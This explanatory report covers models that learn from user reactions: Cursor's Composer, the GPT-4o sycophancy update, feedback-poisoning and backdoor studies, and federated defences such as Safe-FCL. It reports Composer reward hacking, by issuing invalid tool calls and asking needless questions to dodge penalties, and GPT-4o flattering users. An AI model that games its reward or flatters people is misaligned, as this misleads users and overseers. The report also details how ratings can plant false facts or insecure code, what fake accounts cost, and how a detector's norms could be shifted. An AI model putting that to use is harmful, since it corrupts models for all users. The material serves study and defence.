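The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor needs large batches of reactions because individual reactions are a noisy guide to quality. The short cycle ensures that nearly all the reactions are to the version being trained.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results:

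| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If 10 per cent of answers previously drew a dissatisfied reply, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would reduce that to about 9.7 per cent. The first two measures resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on. They are good evidence that training changed those reactions, but weaker evidence that the code improved, because people can keep an edit without noticing a bug in it.

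According to a later talk at an AI Engineer conference (2026), Cursor also uses users' reactions and measurements of live use to help decide what to test and which difficult problems to include in training. A separate inner loop then trains the model on those problems. Repeated complaints can therefore influence what Cursor tries to improve, as well as the rewards for particular answers. According to the talk, Composer 2.5 came out in May 2026 and became the most popular model in Cursor.

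Cursor says it is also exploring adapting Composer to particular organisations by training it on their own developers' reactions. This would give a company's staff more influence over the version they use, much as each drug company in MELLODDY trained its own part of the model.

### Whose reactions count

Cursor's users can keep their data out of training by turning on Privacy Mode. When it is off, Cursor may store their code, prompts and editor actions and use them for training, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. These terms still applied in September 2026, when ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, saved a copy.

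Cursor's *Privacy and data* says that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and that administrators can prevent members from turning it off. Individuals have to turn it on themselves. Composer's training on live use therefore probably draws more heavily on people working alone than on large companies. An employer can refuse training on behalf of all its developers, as a hospital can for its patients' scans. An individual can opt out only for themselves, like the owner of one phone.

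Users had no say when control of the training passed to another company. SpaceX, whose AI unit makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The two companies had already been working together, and *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported on their first joint model in July. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into training one Grok model. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX launched a personal assistant in August.

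By November, the model menu on Cursor's home page (*AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*) listed Grok but no longer Composer. SpaceX then renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor did not say in its acquisition notice whether the five-hour cycle would continue or would now train Grok.

### Two flaws in Composer's rewards

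Reward hacking means earning a high reward, or avoiding a low one, in a way the model's designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns +1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30 per cent chance of success, a genuine attempt earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A discarded example has no effect on training, which is equivalent to earning 0, so training favours the invalid call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. If they also earn −1, a genuine attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

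In the other case, Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring questions even after the model was asking too many. The share of answers containing edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the problem while monitoring live use. The company changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate but has not published the new formula.

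Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing, but this is deliberate. Tab earns 0 when it makes no suggestion, which teaches it not to interrupt. Composer's users had asked for work, so giving the model an easy way to avoid a penalty taught it to avoid the hard parts of the job.

The behaviour of both Composer and GPT-4o affected the feedback that later trained them. Google's keyboard models could influence their training data only slightly. A suggestion may affect what someone types, but the model is still trained to predict the word they typed, and it cannot remove a difficult sentence from the data. Robust aggregation would not have fixed Composer's rewards, because it is designed to guard against dishonest clients, and Composer's users were reacting honestly.

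Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and object when it isn't, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. This safeguard works only if users notice the fault and dislike it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

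OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several weighted rewards. These score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

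An invented example shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one receive these scores:

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs count for 40% | Total if thumbs count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With the same user ratings, training favours the candid answer at the lower weight and the flattering one at the higher weight. The company's choice of weights determines what the model learns from users' ratings. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

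*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, OpenAI described a combination of causes and called this an early assessment. OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much those ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

The problem here came from ordinary people rating answers they liked, not from deliberate manipulation of feedback, which is a separate danger. Limiting each person's influence would not have helped much, because many small influences in the same direction still add up. A median also cannot correct a preference that most users share.

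### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI put the update through several checks before release:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval |
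| Safety tests | OpenAI reports no failure | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Its measures did not capture sycophancy in enough detail |

GPT-4o's A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people like flattery, their ratings will train the model to flatter and then make the flattering version look better in the test. Composer's A/B test had a similar weakness because it also measured users' reactions.

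The expert testers provided more independent evidence, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that strange behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down, so relying on testers' impressions feels risky.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with behaviour even when metrics looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even subtle changes. Volunteers could warn the company sooner but were not offered a veto. OpenAI also said it was exploring ways to bring "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, but it did not describe how users might make a binding decision.

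### Withdrawing an update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

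Users' feedback helped OpenAI spot the fault, but only the company could restore the old model.

Fast retraining would make this kind of repair harder. In the two days OpenAI spent watching the new model, a five-hour cycle could have produced nine more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. The company would then have to work out which version introduced the fault. A gradual change might also pass every test. If each of ten versions scored 0.3 points lower than the one before, no single drop would look serious, but the total loss would be 3 points. Comparing every version with a fixed older one would reveal the total loss, but Jackson and colleagues do not say whether Cursor does so.

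Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised a broader concern at Davos in 2026, that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release. Repeating automated tests every five hours is feasible, but OpenAI's expert testers, who spend significant time with each new model, would struggle to keep up.

### Who held each power

| Power | Composer | GPT-4o update |
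|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Cursor, which designs the rewards | OpenAI, which chooses the rewards and their weights |
| Admitting contributors | Cursor, which may use data from anyone with Privacy Mode off | OpenAI, which collects ratings from ChatGPT users |
| Proposing a change | Users supply reactions, and Cursor turns them into an update | Users supply ratings, and OpenAI combines them with other rewards |
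| Inspecting it | Cursor, which may store the prompts and code | OpenAI |
| Combining or rejecting it | Cursor | OpenAI |
| Releasing the result | Cursor, after tests | OpenAI, after tests |
| Refusing or reversing it | Users can turn on Privacy Mode, but only Cursor can restore an old version | Users can decline to rate answers, but only OpenAI could restore the old version |

This division of powers is close to the one in Google's keyboard system, except for inspection, even though neither Composer nor GPT-4o was retrained with federated learning. Keeping text on phones gave keyboard users more privacy than Composer's users have, but little more say over the model. Composer's users may also not realise that they are helping to train a model when they keep an edit or send an annoyed reply. Pressing a thumbs-up button is more deliberate, although the person may intend it only as a comment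 on one answer.

Neither company mentions in its account any limit on how much one user can influence the model, like the limits Google set for each phone. If a heavy user's sessions made up 2 million tokens in a batch of 2 billion, that would be one token in every thousand, more than 400 times the largest share of contributions that one phone could make to Google's model for Portugal. Cursor may well reduce the weight of such users, but it has not said so. Neither company has explained how it detects fake accounts, or whether someone who opts out can have the effect of their earlier reactions removed.

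## An experiment in changing a model through its feedback buttons

Unlike the people who pressed thumbs-up on GPT-4o's flattering answers, the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) set out to change a model. In these experiments at MIT and IBM, the attacker could only write prompts and rate answers, but this changed a language model's behaviour for everyone once the ratings were part of its training. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors, also describes thumbs-up ratings as a way for outsiders to shift a model that keeps learning, without breaking into the company that runs it.

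Hilel and colleagues list several reasons why developers had considered ratings safe. One person's votes should have little effect among everyone else's. Earlier research suggested that training on ratings mostly affects a model's tone and style, not its factual knowledge. And users can only react to the model's answers, not write them.

### The attack and the training

The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to give a false or harmful answer some of the time, then upvotes those answers and downvotes the ordinary ones. In a test of such prompts, one model gave the false answer 47 per cent of the time and another 68 per cent.

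Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. A typical run trained it on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from a public collection that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it, so the model had little left to learn from them. A script assigned all the ratings, and no real users took part.

The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and measures how far the new model has moved from it on each answer:

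$$r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the new model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the frozen copy. If training raises an answer's probability from 2 to 6 per cent, $r$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A thumbs-up raises $r$ and a thumbs-down lowers it. The attacker hopes the change will carry over from the attack prompts to other people's questions.

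### Results on multiple-choice questions

Hilel and colleagues tried to plant three things in the model: facts about an imaginary jungle animal called a wag, false financial news such as a one-day fall of 9 per cent in the S&P 500 share index, and a habit of writing insecure code. The code skipped a standard check of a website's identity, which would let an eavesdropper intercept data. The main test paired a poisoned answer with an ordinary one for each question and recorded which the model assigned a higher probability.

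| Planted content | Poisoned answer chosen before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, simpler attack | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, stronger attack | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% |

The simpler attack on the invented animal made the model choose the poisoned answer about half the time, as it would if it picked at random. This is a serious loss of accuracy, but it does not show that the model had firmly learned the false information. When the researchers wrote the poisoned answers themselves, which ordinary users cannot do, the model chose them 97 per cent of the time.

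The model's score on a short general-knowledge exam barely changed. A developer who tested only general ability before release would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Open-ended answers and other training methods

When asked open questions, the kind most people ask a chatbot, the model wrote the insecure code in 60 per cent of its answers after training on the usual 200 poisoned examples. But the invented facts and false news did not appear in its answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. They appeared in 16 per cent of answers in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000.

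Hilel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a fact that conflicts with its knowledge. Zephyr had presumably been trained on plenty of code with and without the security check, but it had learned nothing about wags. If this explanation is right, coding assistants are more exposed than the multiple-choice results suggest, and factual answers are less exposed.

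The attack was also much weaker with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model chose the invented fact in 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. With KTO, the figure on the same multiple-choice test was 51 to 65 per cent, though Hilel and colleagues call the two results comparable. The DPO result suggests that the weakness is not unique to KTO, but it gives less reason to think the weakness is equally serious with other methods.

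Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, also found large differences between training methods. Their attacker had more power and could swap the preferred and rejected answers in the training data whenever a trigger phrase appeared. With DPO, poisoning 2 per cent of the pairs made a small model comply with every harmful request that contained the trigger. Poisoning 5 per cent had little effect with another common method, which first trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward.

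That resistance failed against a combination of two attacks that each looked harmless alone. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor in an earlier stage of training and found that clean preference training switched it off, but poisoned preferences brought it back.

Hilel and colleagues did not test any commercial system, and companies may filter ratings in ways they do not disclose. In the GPT-4o update, thumbs ratings were one of several rewards, so it is unclear whether the attack would work on ChatGPT. The researchers contacted major providers about the weakness.

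### Why the count matters more than the share

The false-news experiments varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples separately, with 240 training runs for each combination. The effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned examples. According to the revised paper, the attack succeeded 73 per cent of the time even when ordinary examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1, compared with 34 per cent without poisoning.

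That comparison may overstate how well the attack works when poisoned examples are diluted. The paper's first version gives the same 73 per cent for 1,000 poisoned examples added to 10,000 ordinary ones. Its other figures still support the general point. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the success rate from 27 to 85 per cent, a gain of 58 points. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the gain was 41 points. The poisoned share was nearly three-quarters smaller (9 per cent rather than 33), but the gain was only about 30 per cent smaller.

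The arithmetic of training helps explain this. A training program works through its examples in batches, and each batch moves the model by the average of its examples' pushes. If $g_i$ is the push from example $i$, $B$ is the number of examples in a batch and $\eta$ is the step size, the total change after one pass through the data is roughly

$$\sum_{\text{batches}}\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}g_i=\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_i g_i$$

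Hilel and colleagues used batches of 33, so 100 poisoned examples supplied about three full steps' worth of movement. This was true whether the whole pass took 64 steps, with 2,000 ordinary examples, or 306 steps, with 10,000. Adding ordinary examples lengthens training but doesn't weaken the poisoned ones. But in a single round of federated averaging, the server divides by the number of participants, so each added honest client dilutes the attack.

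The formula is a simplification because each push depends on what the model has already learned. Ordinary examples can also cancel the poison if they push the other way. Hilel and colleagues think this didn't happen in their experiment because the ordinary examples were about unrelated subjects. In a real product, thousands of people might ask about the S&P 500 and reject the false answer, but few would ask about a wag.

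In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

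The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing chatbot, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But their attacker supplied whole documents or answers rather than ratings, and the bad behaviour appeared only after a trigger. Ordinary text almost never contains such a trigger, so training on it should do little to remove the behaviour, though further training on clean text did slowly weaken one of their backdoors. Their results make it more plausible that a fixed number of ratings could be enough, but do not show what that number would be for a commercial assistant.

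Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy that had been told to answer in German. Every prompt for those lists included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without that name to the training data, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael.

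Clarke and colleagues explain that the poisoned examples alone did not show whether German went with number lists or with the name Michael. The clean examples showed that it went with the name. This experiment also trained the model on answers instead of ratings, and the effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. But the experiment shows that a developer could test a suspicious batch by itself, find no effect and then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

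### Five ratings per account

Federated systems limit how much each client contributes, and a company could do the same with ratings. Suppose an attacker needs 100 poisoned examples and each account may contribute five. The attacker then needs 20 accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a general formula for the cost, apart from any preparation:

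$$\text{cost}=\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of votes needed, $m$ is the limit per account, and the two values of $c$ are the costs of an account and of a single vote. The brackets mean rounding up.

Accounts can be very cheap. Many websites verify new users by sending a code to a phone number, and some vendors sell access to numbers for this purpose. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, verifying enough accounts for 100 examples would cost:

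| Limit per account | Accounts needed | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examples | 2 | $0.52 | $0.20 | $9.86 |
| 5 examples | 20 | $5.20 | $2.00 | $98.60 |
| 1 example | 100 | $26.00 | $10.00 | $493.00 |

These are minimum costs, because some verifications fail and the attacker also has to operate the accounts without getting caught. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Even at the lower rate, 20 accounts would cost about $25 if the attacker had to pay for every failure. Twenty phones would cost $500, at the $25 each that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated.

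A limit on ratings therefore works only as well as the company's identity checks. Requiring a payment card or an identity document would make fake accounts harder to create, but it would also exclude honest people who lack one or want to stay anonymous. According to the leaderboard study, even requiring a login can change who takes part and how they behave. The study also notes that a rich attacker could hire real people, who would pass any identity check.

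The limit also restricts honest experts. If a pharmacist found 100 wrong answers about the same drug and rated them all down, only five ratings would count. The pharmacist would need 19 colleagues to help to have the full effect. An attacker could buy the same influence for $5.20 by using fake accounts, which the pharmacist would probably not consider.

The leaderboard study suggests basing the limit on honest users' activity, for example by setting it at the median. Half of honest users would then keep all their votes. But the most active users would lose some, and they might include the people who know most about a subject.

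### Clipping, medians and noise

Every thumbs-up is the same size, so clipping single ratings would do nothing. The company would have to compute one model update from all of an account's ratings and clip that. Suppose each rating produces an update of length 1 and the limit is 5. If an attacker uses one account to submit 100 ratings that all push the model in the same direction, they add up to an update of length 100, which clipping reduces to 5.

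Clipping has less effect on someone who rates 100 answers on unrelated subjects. Updates in unrelated directions only partly add up, so their combined length is only $\sqrt{100}=10$. Clipping therefore halves the effect of each rating, whereas it cuts the effect of each of the attacker's ratings to a twentieth. The pharmacist's ratings all concern one drug, so clipping would treat them like the attacker's.

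A median across every account would ignore obscure subjects, just as it would ignore rare words in a keyboard model. This would block the planted fact, but also any correction to it. If the median covers only accounts that rated the subject, a few fake accounts can control the result. As *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) points out, an attacker can outvote the honest participants on an item with one more identity than they have. If seven real people had rated answers about a rare disease, eight fake American accounts, costing about $2, could outvote them. Outvoting 10,000 people on a popular subject would cost about $2,600.

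*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who give false ratings to get a model they prefer. It proves that, under one existing training method, a single such person can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to have a strong preference about something that nobody, including them, cares about.

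The proposed remedy estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under certain assumptions, people then gain little by lying. But the method needs many ratings from each person to estimate their preferences well, so a limit of five ratings per person would undermine it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that any method that removes every incentive to lie can serve a group of $k$ people $k$ times worse than the best possible model. The proof uses a classic result about elections: a voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one particular voter or choose between only two fixed options.

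Random noise can hide how a person voted. In the method that *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes, software keeps each rating with probability

$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1}$$

and reverses it otherwise. At $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, it keeps three ratings in four. An attacker's 100 identical ratings become about 75 for the false answer and 25 against. The attacker has lost half of the original lead but still has less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing the majority. Five people who all correct an error have about a 10 per cent chance that most of their ratings will come out reversed.

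This setting protects one rating at a time. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people usually give several, and that fully protecting them with this method makes the ratings much less useful. To spread the same $\varepsilon$ over five ratings, the software would have to keep each with a probability of only about 55 per cent. The attacker's 100 ratings would then produce an average lead of 11, with a typical random error of 10, so the noise would often hide the attack, but it would hide 100 honest corrections just as often. Strong noise therefore favours popular opinions over specialist knowledge, since a preference shared by 100,000 people would still have a clear lead of about 10,900, with an error of about 316.

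### Checking ratings before training

A company that collects ratings can usually read each one along with its prompt, unlike a server that uses secure aggregation. It can look for accounts that submit ratings unusually fast or for sudden changes in how people rate a subject. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a 400 per cent rise in five-star ratings for one tool, all from a single region. A careful attacker could avoid such an obvious pattern. In the leaderboard study, attackers evaded one detection method by voting like other users whenever their target was not involved.

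Monitoring can also flag a genuine correction as an attack. If a medical conference announced that a common dosage was dangerous, hundreds of doctors in one city might start rejecting the old answer on the same day. The software would need a way to check whether they were right, because their ratings alone would look much like a campaign by fake accounts.

A company could instead use ratings only as tips. Its staff would check disputed answers against reliable sources and write the training examples themselves. One pharmacist's report might then be enough to correct an error, and a thousand fake accounts could not teach the model a falsehood unless the staff believed it. But checking takes time and expertise, and users whose corrections the staff rejected would have no way to change the model.

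## Language models that keep learning from many clients

Cursor and OpenAI could read the conversations that shaped their models. Other researchers want language models to keep learning from many clients without collecting the clients' text. This requires combining federated learning with continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and must keep its earlier abilities. For assistants that act on a user's behalf, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning as using interactions and feedback to update the model's parameters, a lasting store outside the model, or both. Federated designs have mostly focused on updating the parameters.

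### Why clients send adapters

A modern language model is too large to send back and forth in every round, so clients train and send a LoRA adapter instead. The adapter leaves a layer's table of parameters, $W$, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $2{,}048 \times 2{,}048$ matrix, it holds about 4.2 million parameters. $B$ might be $2{,}048 \times 16$, and $A$ might be $16 \times 2{,}048$. Together they would hold 65,536 parameters, one sixty-fourth as many.

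*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter with 17.4 million parameters for a phone model with 1.7 billion. The adapter takes up 35 megabytes, while the whole model would take about 3.4 gigabytes in the same format. The adapter is within the 10 to 20 million parameters that phones could handle in Google's old keyboard system, but the phone must also run the full model to train the adapter.

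Averaging an adapter's two tables separately can give the wrong change, because the change is their product. Suppose two clients each want to raise a parameter by 3. One has $B=1$ and $A=3$, and the other has $B=3$ and $A=1$. The averages are 2 and 2, whose product is 4 instead of 3. *SDFLoRA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by stacking the clients' tables side by side, so that the product is the weighted average of their changes. The stacked adapter grows with every client, so the server compresses it by discarding the weakest patterns. Shen and colleagues expect these to be mostly noise, but the discarded patterns could include one that only a few clients contributed.

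### Forgetting, and no final version to audit

When a model trains on a new task, it can lose abilities it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the main model keeps its original abilities recoverable, because the operator can remove the adapter. But the adapter itself can still forget earlier tasks. According to *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (Pasquali, Barros and colleagues, 2026), the damage depends on how much successive tasks conflict. If a new task changes the adapter in ways that conflict with an earlier task, it can overwrite what the adapter had learned.

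*Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines two common remedies for forgetting in federated learning. Elastic regularisation limits changes to parameters that were important for earlier tasks. Synthetic replay trains the model on generated examples in place of old data, which helps when clients no longer have the originals.

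Continual learning also removes the natural moment for an audit, because the model has no finished version. As with Composer, the operator has to keep testing the model and deciding whether to release it. Attackers can change their methods between tasks, so a defence that worked on the first task may fail on a later one.

### How Safe-FCL judges each client

In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for this situation. They trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, in a simulated federation of ten clients. Three clients were malicious and trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model learned about four subjects in turn, for 100 rounds each: physical safety, privacy, deception and digital security. Each round used three clients picked at random, so attackers were a majority of those picked in about 18 per cent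 of rounds. That is too often to rely on a rule such as the median, which needs an honest majority.

Safe-FCL relies first on a detector, a separate model that gives each adapter update a risk score. Ma and colleagues train it on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, and train it again for each new subject. The detector could forget old attacks as it learns new ones, so they remove any part of a change to its parameters that would disturb the patterns it used before. If training would change two parameters by 3 and 4, and earlier tasks relied on the first, they make only the change of 4.

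To judge a client, Safe-FCL runs a trial on the client's data, separate from the training that produces its real update. The detector examines the adapter after each batch of examples. If it flags a share $\rho$ of the batches, the client's safety score is

$$s=(1-\rho)^\eta$$

where $\eta$ sets how harsh the penalty is. With $\eta=2$, a client with four of its ten batches flagged scores 0.36. The server multiplies each client's usual weight by its score, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If three clients have equal amounts of data and score 1, 0.8 and 0.2, their weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

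Because of the rescaling, three clients that looked equally dangerous would still get a third of the weight each. Safe-FCL therefore skips a round if the average safety score falls below a threshold, leaving the model unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, two clients scoring 0 would cancel a round even if the third scored 1, so attackers who cannot corrupt the model could still waste honest clients' work.

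The last step looks at the adapter's modules, which are the pairs of tables attached to different parts of the model. For each module, the server keeps a running record of how large updates usually are and which way they point. It measures how far a client's real update exceeds the usual size or departs from the usual direction. From this deviation, $D$, it calculates how much of the client's influence on that module to keep:

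$$g=e^{-\lambda(1-s)D}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the filter. With $\lambda=1$ and $D=2$, a client with a safety score of 0.8 keeps 67 per cent of its influence on the module, while one with a score of 0.2 keeps 20 per cent. A client with a perfect score keeps all of its influence, however strange its update. This protects honest clients with unusual data but makes the defence depend heavily on the detector. A client that behaved well in the trial and then sent a different update would pass the module check automatically.

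### Safety scores after each task

Ma and colleagues tested the shared model on harmful requests after it learned each subject. The table gives the percentage of answers that a rule-based test classified as safe, averaged over the subjects learned so far. It includes two of the three versions of Safe-FedLLM, an earlier defence that also inspects adapter updates.

| Method | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 |
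|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.6 | 59.7 | 45.5 | 53.8 |
| FLAME | 64.3 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step version | 84.4 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 90.8 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow version | 53.4 | 90.6 | 80.5 | 92.1 |
| Safe-FCL | 90.4 | 93.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |

Safe-FCL finished far ahead of plain averaging but only 0.4 points ahead of the best earlier method. The scores are consistent with a test of 429 harmful requests per subject, which would make that lead 7 answers out of 1,716. When the subjects came in a different order, Safe-FCL scored 88.1 per cent, compared with 85.7 for the best earlier method and 57.7 for plain averaging.

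On these four subjects, the final score was slightly higher, at 92.8 per cent, without the step of judging modules separately. The step did help on a fifth subject, discrimination, which the detector had not been trained on. The full system scored 95.6 per cent there, compared with 88.6 without the step. These scores measure only safety, so a model that refused every request would get 100.

The results after the third task show why a continually trained model needs repeated audits. On requests about the first subject alone, the step version of Safe-FedLLM scored 92.1 per cent after the second task, 47.6 after the third and 92.5 after the fourth. An auditor who skipped the test after the third task would have missed the drop. Anyone using the model then would have received unsafe answers to about half of those requests.

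### From ten clients to millions

A small simulation can show that a defence works against a particular attack, and any failures can reveal problems to look for in a larger system. Success is weaker evidence that the defence would work with millions of users. Ma and colleagues knew which clients were malicious when they trained their detector, whereas an operator would have to invent attacks for training and hope that real ones looked similar. Ma and colleagues also left attackers who coordinate or adapt to the defence for future work.

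Another difficulty is that when attackers are rare, a detector may flag mostly honest clients. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of malicious clients and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. With three attackers among ten clients, most of those it flags will be malicious. With a million phones, of which 0.1 per cent are malicious, it would flag 950 attackers and 49,950 honest users. People with unusual data would probably be overrepresented among the honest users flagged. The server also has to examine individual updates, so Safe-FCL would need trusted hardware or some other way to hide those updates from the operator.

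Other tests have been even smaller. In *GuidaPA*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot for the Italian public administration with two clients, which had 32 and 45 examples. They ran the whole federation on one workstation, and the model learned a single task. Its answers were nearly as good as those of a model trained on the combined data, an encouraging result for two offices that want to share a chatbot. In *Towards Continuous Intelligence Growth*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025) write that the federated version of their image generator "scales to millions of devices", but they report no federated experiment.

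Safe-FCL's record of normal updates could also shift over time. The server adds only updates that look safe and close to normal, so a sudden attack should barely move the record, but a patient attacker could shift it gradually by staying just inside the tolerance. Ma and colleagues did not test this, but their formula allows a rough estimate. If attackers supply a third of the accepted updates and always make them 65 per cent larger than the current norm, while honest updates stay the same size, the norm settles about 28 per cent above its starting level. If attackers supply two-thirds, it settles at 2.7 times the starting level.

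Honest clients can therefore stop a minority from changing what counts as a normal update, at least in size. This does not help if the honest clients' own behaviour is the problem. If most users rewarded flattery, updates that taught flattery would become normal, and a client whose updates discouraged it would look suspicious.

### A shared adapter and a personal one

Averaging suits what clients have in common, but it weakens what makes each of them different. Several designs therefore give every client two adapters. In the system of Shen and colleagues, a round has four steps:

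1. The server sends out the shared adapter.
2. Each client trains it together with a personal adapter that never leaves the client.
3. The client uploads only the shared adapter. If the system uses differential privacy, the client clips and adds noise to the shared part during training.
4. The server combines the shared adapters and compresses the result for the next round.

The client's model uses both adapters at once. The personal one never leaves the client, so it needs no added noise and can fit the client's data more closely. *FedLAFP* (2026) also keeps private the settings that determine how much each adapter contributes. *A Survey on Foundation Models for Personalized Federated Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier design of this kind, FedDPA. Lin and colleagues suggest that in an image generator, the shared adapter could hold general skills while the personal one learned a user's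 preferred style.

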